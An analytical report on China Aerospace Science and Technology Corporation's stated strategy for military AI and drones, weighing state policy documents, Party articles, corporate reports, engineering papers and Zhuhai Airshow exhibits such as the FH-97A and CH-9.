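# CASC's stated strategy on intelligent and unmanned military systems

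## CASC and the state policies behind its work on military AI

The China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation (CASC, 航天科技) is a state-owned group that builds China's main space rockets, its intercontinental nuclear missiles and two families of military drones. China's leaders want artificial intelligence in the country's weapons and command systems, and CASC is one of the firms that would have to integrate it. The group's statements about this work appear in Party articles, corporate reports and exhibits at arms fairs, and they use the language of three state policies. The first is the armed forces' doctrine of "intelligentization". The second is the Party's policy of military-civil fusion, under which the defence and civilian economies share technology, firms and money. The third is a national AI plan that the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in July 2017 and that runs to 2030.

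### The group and its two drone makers

China's central government owns CASC and supervises it through a commission for state assets. The Space Review counted 96 of China's more than 150,000 state-owned enterprises under the commission's direct administration, and described CASC as one of the two main ones in space. CASC holds most of the country's space technology and runs the Tiangong space station programme. It reports 73 orbital launches in 2025, a record for the group.

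CASC says it is China's only manufacturer of intercontinental nuclear missiles, according to *China Aerospace Science and Technology (CASC)*, a profile by Don't Bank on the Bomb, a campaign that tracks the makers of nuclear arms. CASC also makes the DF-26, an intermediate-range missile that can carry a nuclear or conventional warhead. The group consists of eight large research and production complexes, 11 specialized companies, 13 listed companies and a number of smaller units. The profile gives CASC's 2024 revenue as $9.6 billion, a figure from the Defense News list of the top 100 arms companies. That list ranks firms by defence sales, so the figure probably leaves out most of the civilian space business and understates the group's total size.

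The second big space group, the China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation (CASIC, 航天科工), is easy to confuse with CASC. The government created both by splitting a single state corporation in 1999, and their Chinese short names differ only in the last character. Both also number their research academies, so "Fourth Academy" can mean CASC's maker of solid rocket motors or CASIC's maker of ballistic missiles. CASIC is mainly a missile firm, strong in air defence and cruise missiles, but it also builds drones. One of these is the WJ-700, an armed jet drone, which is not part of CASC's unmanned programme.

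CASC's own drones come from two largely unrelated branches. The China Academy of Aerospace Aerodynamics, which developed around wind-tunnel testing, makes the Rainbow (Caihong, or CH) family. It controls Aerospace CH UAV, the Shenzhen-listed company that holds its drone business. Aerospace Times Feihong Technology makes the Feihong (FH) family. It is a subsidiary of China Aerospace Times Electronics, a Shanghai-listed company under CASC's electronics arm, the Ninth Academy. Because both drone businesses sit inside listed companies that must publish accounts, outsiders can see more of them than of CASC's strategic missile business.

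### Intelligentization

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, calls building AI into weapons, command and operations "intelligentization" (智能化). The PLA considers this the third stage of modernization, after mechanization, which gave the forces tanks, ships and aircraft, and informatization (信息化), which linked them through sensors, data and networks. In the third stage, software takes over part of the perceiving, planning and deciding that people do in a networked force.

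The idea was circulating before the national AI plan. Kania's February 2017 testimony to a US congressional commission, *Chinese Advances in Unmanned Systems and the Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, described a PLA that meant to move beyond informatization. Kania traced part of the thinking to the 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a book from the PLA's Academy of Military Science, whose strategists foresaw "unmanned, intangible, silent warfare". Kania expected fairly conventional near-term uses for unmanned systems: reconnaissance, combined reconnaissance and strike, electronic warfare, and relaying data to missiles whose targets lie over the horizon. A more radical prospect was swarms, groups of drones that coordinate with each other, which Kania thought could one day attack major US platforms such as aircraft carriers.

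Xi Jinping officially endorsed military intelligentization in October 2017, when he told the 19th Party Congress to speed it up. The 2019 defence white paper described intelligentized war as approaching. In 2020 the Party leadership changed its guidance, telling the PLA to develop mechanization, informatization and intelligentization together instead of finishing one before starting the next. At the 20th Party Congress in 2022, Xi called for faster development of "unmanned, intelligent" combat forces, the phrase that most closely matches CASC's products. The target dates for these policies are 2027, the PLA's centenary, then 2035 for basic modernization and mid-century for a "world-class" military. The 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, continues the same policy.

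These phrases pair "unmanned" with "intelligent", but the two are separate properties. A drone that a pilot flies by remote control is unmanned but hardly intelligent. Autonomy is a system's ability to perform a named function, such as navigation, target recognition or attack, without human input, and a drone may have it for one function but not others. CASC was selling unmanned aircraft well before the PLA asked for intelligent ones, so the number of drone types it offers is poor evidence of progress in intelligentization.

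### Military-civil fusion in a firm that already makes weapons

CASC is a state-owned arms maker, and under military-civil fusion the state wants it to make more use of the civilian economy. Western accounts of the policy usually focus instead on private technology companies that the state draws into defence work.

A listed subsidiary can fund development by selling shares to ordinary investors while the state group keeps control. The Rainbow drone business became part of a listed company around the end of 2017, when Nanyang Technology, a maker of industrial films in Zhejiang province, acquired it from the aerodynamics academy in exchange for shares. The academy became Nanyang's controlling shareholder, and the company later renamed itself after the drones.

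CASC adapts military products for civilian use. The first Long March rockets were developed from ballistic missiles, so CASC was selling civilian versions of military hardware long before the policy had a name. The Rainbow drone family also includes models for aerial survey. The Space Review describes a broader effect, in which China's commercial space firms cluster around the state groups to recruit staff and draw on their research, finance and technology.

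For AI, the most important transfers under military-civil fusion are from private firms and universities to CASC, because China's strength in machine learning lies largely outside the old defence groups. Fusion policy officially encourages CASC to buy algorithms, chips and engineering help from these firms and universities, and local governments have written similar encouragement into their own programmes. One example is the *Tianjin Municipal Action Plan for Military-Civil Fusion Special Projects in Intelligent Technology* (translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology), which the city drafted partly to carry out the national AI plan. Such documents show that officials would welcome a transfer to CASC, but it would take a contract, a joint laboratory or a procurement notice to show that one took place.

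### What the 2017 AI plan contains

The State Council set targets for three dates. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), by a group of specialists in Chinese technology policy, provides the text in English.

| Date | Level of AI | Core AI industry | Related industries | Defence in the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the world's advanced level | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan | None |
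| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in basic theory; some technologies world-leading | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan | "National defense construction" among the fields of wide use |
| 2030 | World-leading; China the world's primary AI innovation centre | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan | National defence again among the fields, with deeper use |

All the plan's figures concern industry. It lists defence as a field of application alongside manufacturing, medicine and cities but gives no figures for it, so the plan provides no measure of what a weapons maker should have achieved by 2020 or 2025.

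The planners give much more detail on autonomous unmanned systems. Under basic theory, they want research on how such systems sense together, coordinate, and make and optimize decisions. Under key technologies, they list computing architectures, perception of complex surroundings, precise real-time positioning and adaptive navigation. They also want shared platforms on which developers can build and test autonomous systems from open, modular parts, and they name drone control and space robots among the uses. Most of their examples are civilian, including cars, ships, trains, service robots, polar and marine robots, and automated factories. For products, they ask for "consumer and commercial" unmanned aircraft, and they count drones among the fields in which China already has an advantage and should create leading global brands.

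The plan's passage on "swarm intelligence" (群体智能) technology concerns the internet, mass collaboration and knowledge sharing at a scale of tens of millions, which is closer to crowdsourcing than to the drone swarms CASC shows. The translators variously use "swarm", "mass", "collective", "group" and "crowd". The plan covers coordination among machines under a different heading, autonomous coordination and control, which does match CASC's work. Counting uses of the word "swarm" would therefore exaggerate how closely the plan matches that work.

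*Collaborative Multiple Autonomous Systems* (Xue, Fang et al., 2024), an article in the journal of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, describes cooperation among autonomous machines as a main focus of the national AI plan and a core technology for defence. Zheng Nanning, a co-author, sits on the plan's advisory committee, which gives this description some weight.

The plan has a short section on military-civil fusion, in which the State Council asks for regular communication among research institutes, universities, enterprises and "military industry units", and for AI technology to pass in both directions between military and civilian use. It names three military uses: command and decision-making, defence equipment, and war-gaming, which DigiChina translates as "military deduction". The State Council also wants basic AI research to be oriented towards shared military and civilian use (以军民共享共用为导向),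 a phrase missing from the English version. It invites strong civilian research teams, translated in the English version as "people's scientific research forces", to join major defence projects. Elsewhere in the plan, it asks for military and civilian users to share the new AI platforms.

A later State Council policy, "AI Plus", added civilian targets. OODA Loop's *China's State Council Issues Strategic Guidance on AI* summarizes them as 70% penetration of intelligent applications by 2027, more than 90% by 2030 and an "intelligent economy" by 2035. Defence is not among the six sectors the policy covers.

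### Who carries the plan out

The 2017 plan uses the phrase "military industry units", which covers CASC, CASIC and every other state arms maker, but it does not name any company.

The State Council gave overall coordination to a leading group on science and technology reform. It made the Ministry of Science and Technology responsible, with other departments, for the major research projects, and put the office that implements the plan inside that ministry. According to CSET's *Profiles of Members of China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee*, the office brings together 15 ministries and commissions, and the ministry announced the advisory committee on November 15, 2017. The committee has 27 members: 17 academicians, three researchers, two professors and five people from industry. The list does not show that CASC has a seat. Li Bohu, an academician on the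 committee who made a career in the missile industry, comes from CASIC, so an adviser described as "aerospace" is not necessarily from CASC.

The ministry chose mostly private companies to lead national AI platforms. According to DigiChina's *Drafting China's National AI Team for Governance* (2019), the first four, chosen in November 2017, were Baidu for autonomous driving, Alibaba for smart cities, Tencent for medical imaging and iFlytek for speech. SenseTime followed in 2018 for computer vision. *China Adds Huawei, Hikvision to National AI Innovation Platform* (Zhao, 2019) lists the ten that the ministry added in August 2019: Huawei, Hikvision, Yitu, JD.com, MiningLamp, Megvii, Qihoo 360, Ping An, Tomorrow Advancing Life and Xiaomi.

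CASC is not among the fifteen platform companies. DigiChina reads the selection as a departure from the government's older practice of reserving partnerships on strategic assets and sensitive information for state-owned enterprises, because officials had come to see that AI was advancing fastest elsewhere. However, the controlling shareholder of Hikvision, which is on the list, is China Electronics Technology Group, a state defence-electronics conglomerate. A defence group could thus be represented through a publicly traded subsidiary with a large civilian business. CASC also had publicly traded subsidiaries, but none with a comparable position in commercial AI. The platform companies must open their tools and data to other firms, and CASC may well use them, as any Chinese developer can.

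### CASC's part: the record and the inference

The firmest link between CASC and state planning for unmanned systems predates the AI plan. In the February 2017 testimony, Kania described a drone expert group under the military's equipment authorities that advised on research and development. Its members included specialists from a drone institute in CASC's Ninth Academy, the branch to which Feihong belongs. This documented advisory role concerns military drones in general. Kania also mentioned a separate expert group on intelligent unmanned systems under the Central Military Commission, the Party body that commands the PLA, but did not identify any CASC members.

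There is less public evidence about CASC's role in research projects under the AI plan. In its *New Generation AI Major Project 2020 Application Guide*, China's Ministry of Science and Technology offered 560 million yuan of state money for 22 research tasks. Autonomous intelligent systems are one of the wider programme's five directions. Bidders for work on common technologies and on applications had to contribute at least two yuan of their own for each yuan from the state, and up to ten organizations could share a project. A CASC institute could have joined such a consortium, but the guide is a call for bids and does not list the winners. Neither the guide nor the plan links a CASC laboratory to the programme.

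The rest of the case for CASC's role is that it offers the kind of coordinated autonomous machines the planners asked for, which is weak evidence that the plans prompted its work. State research programmes had funded work on unmanned systems since the early 2000s, according to Kania, and Chinese firms had been showing advanced drones at Zhuhai since the middle of that decade. The planners may have written down what industry was already doing. Their priorities are also broad enough that almost any Chinese robotics firm could claim to fit them. In addition, a CASC product being on sale does not mean that the PLA has a programme for it. Kania saw no evidence in early 2017 that any PLA service had acquired the Rainbow drones that CASC was exporting, although the same testimony mentions ground troops with the CH-802, a small hand-launched model that carries the Rainbow designation.

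CASC answers to the government that wrote the plan, so its managers would be unwise to ignore a national priority, whether or not the text assigned them a task. The plan can reasonably be read as a direction set by CASC's owner, but calling any particular CASC drone a product of it would go too far. The group's absence from the civilian lists proves little about its military work. The PLA sets requirements for unmanned weapons and buys them through its own departments, in a process Kania called relatively opaque. A CASC contract for military AI would most likely go through those departments and never appear in a science ministry document.

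## What CASC's leaders and corporate reports say

CASC's leaders gave their clearest recent account of their plans in *Answering the Times with Hard Work and Responsibility in Building a Space Power* (CASC's Party leadership group, 2026), which People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper, printed on June 26, 2026. The leadership group is the committee of senior Party members that heads the company. The first of the article's four parts covers the armed forces, and the others cover space programmes, new industries and cooperation abroad.

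Articles like this let the heads of a state company show their superiors that they have understood the Party's priorities. CASC's leaders have the authority to act on what they write, so the article is the best public guide to the company's official direction. However, they commit to very little in it. In the section on space, they promise to help land Chinese astronauts on the Moon before 2030. In the military section, they give no budget, quantity or delivery date for any weapon, and the only deadline is the PLA's own centenary goal for 2027.

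### The military pledges

The Party group calls strengthening the military CASC's first duty. It quotes the 15th Five-Year Plan on expanding "new-domain, new-quality" combat forces (新域新质作战力量), making them ready for real combat and organizing them into systems. It then pledges to speed up the intelligentization of equipment, and in the same sentence lists three tiers of research:

- major system-level projects, which CASC will "plan and justify";
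- "background" projects that should give rise to new types of space equipment, which it will "justify and carry out";
- new-domain, new-quality projects to lead future development, which it will "cultivate and tackle".

The wording suggests that most of this work is at an early stage. "Justify" (论证) refers to the studies that establish what a weapon is for and whether it is feasible. In Chinese defence research, a "background" project is usually aimed at a particular future weapon but comes before any approved programme. The Party group calls the intended result a "reserve" of capabilities, so it is promising research without specifying what CASC will deliver to the PLA by 2030.

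The leaders do not define intelligentization. Li (2025), in *Theory Development of Weapon System of Systems*, a review from CASC's main rocket academy, defines it for weapons that work together as building AI, machine learning and related technologies into the whole collection so that it can sense, decide, act and learn by itself. Li distinguishes intelligence in a single weapon, a group and an entire system, and ranks the last as the most advanced. The definition comes from a 2020 paper that Li cites, so it is common to the field and not a CASC specification.

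Li also says that planners begin a system-level project by writing a combat scenario based on the strategic situation and the balance of forces. They break the scenario into tasks, work out which capabilities the tasks require, and compare these with the forces' existing ones. Designers then analyse the kill chain, the steps from finding a target to striking it, and decide which existing weapons to modify and which new ones to develop. Engineers next connect the sensors, command posts, communications and weapons and test them together, before military units try out the result. Li describes this as a move from delivering equipment to delivering combat capability.

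Li gives Ukraine's "dispatch-style" fighting as one example. Rear command posts received target locations over links such as Starlink and passed them to scattered teams, which accepted strikes much as drivers accept fares. CASC makes satellites, missiles and drones, so it could supply many parts of a similar network. The Party group does not cite Li, though, and the evidence for a connection between the two texts is their shared vocabulary.

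"New-domain, new-quality" is a broad label. *Development of the CCP's Advanced Technology* (Shu, 2024), a chapter in a report from Taiwan's Institute for National Defense and Security Research, traces it to an instruction that Xi gave in 2021. It covers new domains such as space, the deep sea, cyberspace, the electromagnetic spectrum and human cognition, and technologies such as AI, hypersonic weapons and unmanned systems. A hypersonic missile or a satellite from CASC could therefore fit the label as well as a swarm of drones could.

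The article's most combative phrase, about seizing "the high ground of future war", uses a familiar expression. According to Shu, the Chinese leadership already describes these new forces as the high ground of competition between great powers. The Party group uses the expression again for civilian competition in space technology. The phrase indicates that CASC's leaders give the work high priority, but not which weapons they have in mind.

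The demand for low cost could matter more in practice. The leaders want defence equipment that is high in quality, efficient, cheap and sustainable, and they promise weapons that are practical and durable. Low cost is essential for drones that an army expects to lose in large numbers, such as loitering munitions, which circle over an area and then dive on a target. However, the leaders apply the demand to all defence equipment. They probably had missiles chiefly in mind, because their promise that every product will stand up to realistic training uses 发, the Chinese counting word for missiles and rounds of ammunition, rather than the one for aircraft.

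### What the leaders left out, and what CASIC included

The Party group never mentions unmanned systems in the article. It mentions AI once, in the part on new industries, where it lists AI with quantum technology and green hydrogen as fields on the "eve" of a technical breakthrough and future sources of growth. The civilian plans probably cover drones, though not by name, since CASC intends to build aircraft for many uses in the "low-altitude economy", the Chinese term for business based on drones and other low-flying aircraft.

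The phrase "military-civil fusion" is also absent, but the leaders express the same idea in newer terms. They want "new-quality productive forces" and "new-quality combat power" to fuse efficiently and advance each other, which means the civilian and defence economies should support each other.

A few months later, CASIC's Party leadership group (2026) published a comparable article, *Contributing Space Strength to Building a Strong Country and National Rejuvenation*, in the same newspaper. The Party-building website Dangjian carried it on December 1. Much of the wording matches. Both articles use the four-part formula about quality, efficiency, cost and sustainability, the slogan that quality is life and quality is the odds of victory, and the sentence about productive forces and combat power. These passages reflect a shared official vocabulary and reveal little about either company's own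 strategy, so the differences between the articles are more useful.

| Subject | CASC, June 2026 | CASIC, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New-domain, new-quality forces | Quotes the Five-Year Plan | Quotes the Five-Year Plan |
| Unmanned, intelligent forces | No mention | Quotes the plan on building them faster, together with the means to counter them |
| Intelligentization of weapons | Pledges to speed it up | Aims for breakthroughs in key areas |
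| AI by name | A future industry | A tool for factories, supervision, devices, pattern recognition and human-machine teamwork |
| Exports | Satellites, rockets, ground systems and services | Air defence, counter-drone, coastal defence, ground attack and unmanned combat systems |

CASC and CASIC both quote from the plan, but only CASIC includes the line on "unmanned, intelligent combat forces" (无人智能作战力量). In CASIC's article, that line comes directly after the one on new-domain forces, which CASC also quotes. CASC may have left it out deliberately or for lack of space.

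Secrecy may be part of the reason. CASC's leaders name no weapons, although they name three research programmes (Wending, Jimu and Yuyue) in the part on space. But the general subject is not secret. One of CASC's listed subsidiaries tells investors that its unmanned systems are mainly for defence. Xiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Aeronautical and Astronautical Engineering in China*, also write openly about autonomous unmanned combat, and one co-author, Wang Guoqing, is a senior CASC researcher. Secrecy could still explain silence about a particular PLA programme.

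Another possibility is that the two groups divide the work. The plan's line covers countermeasures as well as unmanned forces, and CASIC sells counter-drone systems and is building a low-altitude security business. CASC's leaders may have considered the line more relevant to CASIC, or they may leave drones to their subsidiaries. But they are unlikely to think unmanned weapons don't concern them, because their own group makes two families of them.

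The occasion may also have influenced what CASC chose to cover. CASC was writing in the 70th year of the Chinese space programme, soon after a five-year plan had for the first time included the goal of becoming a "space power", and it wrote mostly about the Moon, Mars, rockets and satellites. But CASIC marked the same anniversary in the same newspaper and did mention unmanned combat systems, so the occasion cannot be the whole explanation. CASC's writers may have thought that "new-domain, new-quality" already covered drones. The two articles are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

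Both articles use "AI" in passages on industry and "intelligentization" in passages on weapons, so the single mention of AI does not show that CASC has little interest in military AI. One article also cannot show a trend. To show that CASC's leaders had dropped unmanned systems from their strategy, one would need earlier statements of the same kind that included those systems.

### What Feihong's parent company tells investors

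China Aerospace Times Electronics, a CASC subsidiary and the listed parent of Feihong, is more specific than the group. Its *2024 环境、社会和公司治理报告* (environmental, social and governance report) says that the company wants to become a leading enterprise in space electronics and unmanned systems, and that it develops, makes and sells unmanned systems "mainly" for national defence. The report also says that Feihong heads the unmanned-systems industry chain for all of CASC. Heading a chain normally means coordinating the other firms in it, so CASC appears to treat unmanned systems as a business line to organize at group level, even though its leaders did not mention them in June 2026.

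The company says that in 2024 its engineers worked out how to land unmanned aircraft on wheels, operate drones with both rotors and fixed wings from ships, and make unmanned helicopters avoid obstacles by themselves. Obstacle avoidance does not imply that the helicopters can select targets. The company also says it continued to upgrade Hongshan, its software for planning and coordinating the missions of many unmanned vehicles, and showed it publicly for the first time at Zhuhai.

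The pages on staff welfare contain some of the better evidence of activity. In August 2024 Feihong took more than 20 relatives of its employees to a test site in Inner Mongolia, and at the Mid-Autumn Festival its managers visited teams at test sites in four provinces and regions. Feihong was evidently running field trials in several parts of the country. The company does not identify the aircraft or functions the teams were testing.

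The spending figures are harder to use because they do not separate out unmanned systems. Times Electronics spent 2.476 billion yuan on research and development in 2024, which it gives as a share of 17.33%. If that is a share of revenue, as is usual, revenue was about 14.3 billion yuan. Research staff made up 26.72% of its 12,936 employees. The research total also covers navigation instruments, chips, connectors, relays and satellite communications equipment, so it sets only an upper limit on what the company could have spent on research into unmanned systems. It excludes the separately listed Rainbow business.

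The company prepared this ESG report for shareholders, regulators and the public under Shanghai Stock Exchange rules, and promised that it contained no false records, misleading statements or major omissions. Its facts and figures are therefore more reliable than a newspaper slogan. The strategic goals do not bind the company in the same way, because it sets no number for "leading enterprise" and would not break a promise to investors by falling short.

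In the same report, Times Electronics lists "science and technology ethics" among the topics that do not apply to it, along with biodiversity and due diligence, and discloses nothing under that heading. At the time, however, the company was selling military drones and developing autonomous mission software. Because the entry concerns disclosure, investors cannot tell from it whether Feihong has internal rules on autonomous weapons.

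### What CASC's engineers write about AI

CASC's researchers discuss AI in much more detail than its leaders do, but largely for purposes other than drones. Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Transformation Strategy of Aerospace Industry*, propose how the space industry should change the way it designs and builds its products. The authors work at CASC's headquarters, its information centre and a systems-engineering academy, and the Chinese Academy of Engineering funded the study. They set out three stages:

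- By 2030, companies finish their internal digital transformation and build shared platforms.
- By 2035, the transformation covers the entire supply chain, with AI in effective use throughout.
- By 2040, AI is embedded in design, manufacturing and cooperation between firms.

Sun and colleagues propose building large AI models by taking a general model, training it further on aerospace data and then adapting it to individual tasks. These include generating designs, speeding up simulations, helping to write software, scheduling production and diagnosing faults. None involves a weapon making decisions in combat. They want the leading space companies to build the models with national laboratories, large internet companies and cloud providers, using both state and commercial computing power. This recommendation fits the expectation that CASC will need outside help with machine learning, but it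 does not show that any such partnership exists.

According to the paper, space companies make too little use of machine learning and large models, their computing power is scattered, and their networks often do not connect. Secrecy rules also limit their use of cloud services. A weapons maker that keeps its data on separate networks will find it hard to assemble the training data for a large model. The paper dates from early 2025, so CASC may since have fixed some of these problems.

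Another group of papers deals with control in flight. CASC's work on this began with rockets. Its control engineers were publishing on "intelligent" control systems in 2019 and on rockets that can learn in 2020. Bao (2023), a guidance specialist who then headed CASC's science and technology committee, has been one of the main advocates. Bao's *Development and Thoughts on Intelligent Empowerment of Airline-flight-mode Aerospace Transportation System* (2025) applies the idea to "smart rockets" that would fly as routinely as airliners. In June 2026, the Party group also promised airline-style space transport, but it did not mention AI in that connection.

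Yu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *智能体特征的控制技术3.0* ("agent-featured control technology 3.0"), explain what "learning while flying" would involve. The authors work at the Beijing Aerospace Automatic Control Institute, which designs rocket control systems for CASC. Suppose that an engine fails during a launch:

1. The control system combines readings from the engines with data from its motion sensors to find the faulty engine.
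2. Software judges what the rocket can still achieve, and chooses between the planned orbit and a safe alternative. Engineers train this software on the ground, through deep reinforcement learning on simulated failures.
3. A planning algorithm calculates a new path, and the controller redistributes its commands among the working parts to keep the rocket stable.

The rocket in this example does most of its learning before launch. In flight it diagnoses, chooses and replans, which is useful autonomy but more modest than the slogan suggests. The same is true of another method from Yu and colleagues, in which the controller estimates how the rocket's body is bending and adjusts its own settings accordingly. Their "lifelong learning" takes place between flights, when engineers use data from earlier launches and tests to correct their models.

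The last part of the paper, on future directions, turns to combat. It proposes large models that recognize targets from several kinds of sensor data, guidance that adapts to an opponent's manoeuvres, and groups of vehicles in which a lead vehicle and its followers share what they detect to avoid obstacles and jamming. It also proposes using AI to control "new-domain, new-quality" vehicles whose behaviour is too complex for an exact mathematical model. The June 2026 article uses the same label, which here seems to refer more to unusual high-performance aircraft or missiles than to ordinary drones. The paper reports no trials of these proposals. Because a journal paper does not commit the company, it is better evidence of what CASC's engineers consider worth attempting than of what CASC has decided to fund.

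The most direct account of unmanned warfare by a CASC researcher is in the 2026 review that Wang Guoqing co-wrote. In it, Xiang and colleagues describe unmanned combat as moving quickly from remote control to intelligent autonomy. They judge that the algorithms for target recognition, mission planning and autonomous decisions are maturing. They are more cautious about swarms, reporting "initial" capabilities and partial breakthroughs in application. They name CASC's Rainbow CH-7 among China's advances in high-altitude, long-endurance drones, but they assess China as a whole and do not separate CASC's work from its competitors'. They also write that some advanced drones still have limited energy storage, resist electronic interference poorly, and depend on foreign suppliers for core components.

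## What CASC shows and claims at the Zhuhai Airshow

CASC's aerodynamics academy alone announced eight types of drone for the 16th Zhuhai Airshow, although the group's leaders did not mention drones in their June 2026 article. The show opened on December 7, 2026 and runs to December 13. Zhao (2026), in *Combat drones to star at Zhuhai show*, calls it China's largest arms showcase and the only regular event where the public can see Chinese military hardware up close, particularly export models.

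Selling abroad is a large part of the airshow's purpose. *Zhuhai Surprises*, in the Indian defence magazine FORCE, described Arabic sales literature beside some exhibits and interpreted it as aimed at buyers in African and West Asian conflict zones. In 2021 Zhang Zhongyang, a CASC vice president, said the plan was to make Feihong an "international top-notch brand", GDN Online reported. The same report quoted Collin Koh, a defence researcher in Singapore, who considered the PLA the main customer for such systems, although Chinese firms also marketed them aggressively for export.

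The show also builds prestige at home and sends signals abroad. The air force and navy exhibit there alongside the manufacturers, and Chinese media cover it as a national occasion. The Diplomat's *Takeaways From China's Zhuhai Air Show 2022* (2022) treated that year's exhibits as a guide to China's military direction: anti-ship missiles for deterrence, unmanned aircraft working with manned ones, and stealth.

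CASC chooses what to exhibit and sets the conditions of any demonstration, which limits what outsiders can learn. A mock-up shows a design's shape and intended role, and a real aircraft shows that CASC has built at least one. A formation flight shows that the control software works in friendly airspace. Outsiders cannot tell from a sales exhibit whether the software can cope with jamming, decoys or enemy fire, what a weapon costs in quantity, or whether the PLA has bought it. An export model may also have weaker sensors or software than the version for China's own forces.

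### From single aircraft to wingmen

In 2016 CASC was mainly selling individual aircraft. Its largest drone at the show, the CH-5, had a 21-metre wingspan and could carry a ton of weapons and sensors. Its chief designer, Shi Wen, advertised a flight time of 60 hours, according to Popular Science's *China's New Fleet Of Drones*. The CH-5's controllers could also link it with the older CH-3 and CH-4 for joint missions, a feature CASC did not yet sell as a separate product.

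The swarm at that show came from Tsinghua University and China Electronics Technology Group, the parent of Hikvision. Their film showed at least two dozen drones flying in formation, exchanging data to work out their routes and searching an area. The drones were unarmed, and the film used computer animation to show them attacking a missile launcher by diving onto it.

Feihong's 2021 display included stealth drones, loitering munitions and aircraft that could both find and strike targets (Liang, 2026, *Upgraded China-made autonomous mission management system to debut at Airshow China 2026*). The group's best-known loitering munition is the FH-901, which can be launched from the ground or from a larger drone. At a forum in Beijing, CASC showed a video of an FH-901 hitting a tank from above and destroying it. *China demonstrates new UAV capabilities*, by Majumdar, reports that the state-owned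 Global Times compared the munition to the American Switchblade. Majumdar does not say whether an operator or software selected the tank, and the publisher, Janes, could not reach CASC for details.

The FH-95 is a reusable drone for electronic warfare, reconnaissance and strikes. It first flew in 2017, went to a "key client" in 2019 and won its first export contract in 2021, according to a Beijing magazine cited in Global Times' *FH-95 electronic warfare UAV to demonstrate cluster flight, long-range precise attack capabilities* (2024). But Kadidal and Parakala (2022) described the drone as new and still being tested. Either Feihong delivered it before testing finished or the 2022 trial involved a newer version.

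The FH-97, shown as a mock-up in 2021, was Feihong's first "loyal wingman", a drone meant to fly beside a manned fighter and take on some of its work. Army Recognition's *FH-97 loyal wingman concept unveiled at Airshow China 2021* (2021) described the general concept as drones that independently fight in the air and support troops on the ground. Liang lists more modest tasks for the FH-97 itself: fast reconnaissance, confirming target positions, correcting artillery fire and assessing damage. GDN Online found that it looked nearly identical to the XQ-58A, an American drone that first flew in 2019, but this resemblance doesn't show that Feihong has the software a wingman needs to keep up with a fighter pilot, which is much harder to produce than a similar airframe.

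In 2022 Feihong returned with the FH-97A, a considerably different design. Altair's *Zhuhai 2022* (2022) noted that it too existed only as a mock-up. Feihong displayed it with the weapons it was meant to carry, including the FH-901. Defense Mirror's *China Unveils FH-97A Multipurpose Loyal Wingman Drone* (2022) described its job as supplying manned aircraft with intelligence and extra firepower. When the FH-97A appeared again in 2024, several analysts expected China to need at least five years to deploy it at scale, according to NextGen Defense's *China's Feihong FH-97A displayed at the Zhuhai air show 2024*.

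Feihong first brought a real FH-97A to the show in 2026. Wu, Fu and Yang (2026), in *第十六届中国航展明日开幕*, a report for state radio, quote CASC's Li Bo on its two roles, air combat and ground attack. Li said that crews could swap its radar, cameras and electronic sensors, and that its internal bay could hold air-to-air missiles or bombs. The reporters list "strong autonomy" among its features and say it can fight alone or in a group, but they do not name any function it performs without a human or report any flight.

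A Global Times column on the same aircraft, *中国先进无人机扎堆亮相珠海* (2026), was more restrained. It notes that the FH-97A's shape has visibly changed since the earlier versions. It predicts that drones will have only limited autonomous combat ability for a long time, and so will depend on manned aircraft such as the two-seat J-20S stealth fighter, whose back-seat pilot can direct them. This judgement is notable because Global Times is a state newspaper with an incentive to praise Chinese drones. A commentary by NIDS, the Japanese defence ministry's research institute, similarly describes the FH-97A as a wingman that manned aircraft would control remotely.

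### More missions and cheaper airframes

CASC unveiled the CH-9, a drone in its Rainbow family, at the 2024 show. Chen's *China Unveils CH-9, Wing Loong-X Platforms For Naval Applications* gives its maximum takeoff weight as 5,000 kilograms. Kadidal's *PLA Air Force showcases new reconnaissance-strike UCAV* reports that the air force displayed a drone at the same show that looked like the CH-9, so a drone related to CASC's export model may be in Chinese service.

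By 2026 CASC was offering the CH-9 in three versions. In *China's CH drone family showcases new frontiers at Airshow China 2026*, Deng (2026) describes one for watching the sea and detecting objects under water, one for air-to-air defence and one for striking ground targets from a distance. Zhao reports that CASC's designers call the aircraft an "all-around war fighter". It has nine weapon mounts and can carry 490 kilograms of munitions, including air-to-air missiles, anti-ship missiles, torpedoes and loitering munitions.

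Zhao gives a range of 11,500 kilometres and an endurance of 40 hours for a fully armed CH-9, but makers usually quote such maximums for a lightly loaded aircraft, since weapons add weight and drag. Deng reports a significant improvement in payload over the CH-5. This is hard to check because the CH-5's advertised one-ton payload included sensors as well as weapons, while the CH-9's 490 kilograms covers only munitions.

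The three versions differ in their sensors and weapons, and neither Deng nor Zhao attributes any of them to AI. Their selling point is that a buyer can equip one airframe for several jobs, which also means CASC doesn't have to design a new aircraft for each.

CASC's other new theme in 2026 was low cost. According to Deng, the academy designed the CH-1B for long endurance and the CH-1C for speed, and intended both from the start to be cheap and mass-produced. Rainbow designer Zhang Yantai presented them as a complementary pair in the Beijing News (新京报) report *彩虹家族亮相珠海航展！彩虹-9、彩虹-1B/C高低搭配* (2026), and said that Rainbow, as part of the "national team", had to cover the full range of drones. The pair fits the leadership's demand for low-cost equipment, but these accounts give no price or production rate for either model.

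CASC's rival AVIC, the state aircraft maker, was more specific. Zhou, Chen and Yu (2026), in *年产量数万架，由“孔明”指挥！*, report that AVIC planned to build its expendable Yunying drones with car-industry methods such as single-stroke stamping and laser welding. AVIC claimed a normal capacity of tens of thousands a year. The project's head said that an interceptor missile often costs millions of dollars and a small Yunying far less, so a defender who fires at every drone loses money on each exchange. Fu Yifei (2026), in *航天科工全域攻防装备五大体系亮相中国航展*, reports that CASIC also brought a cheap attack drone that can act as a decoy. CASC was thus following an industry-wide trend and, judging by the public figures, was not leading it.

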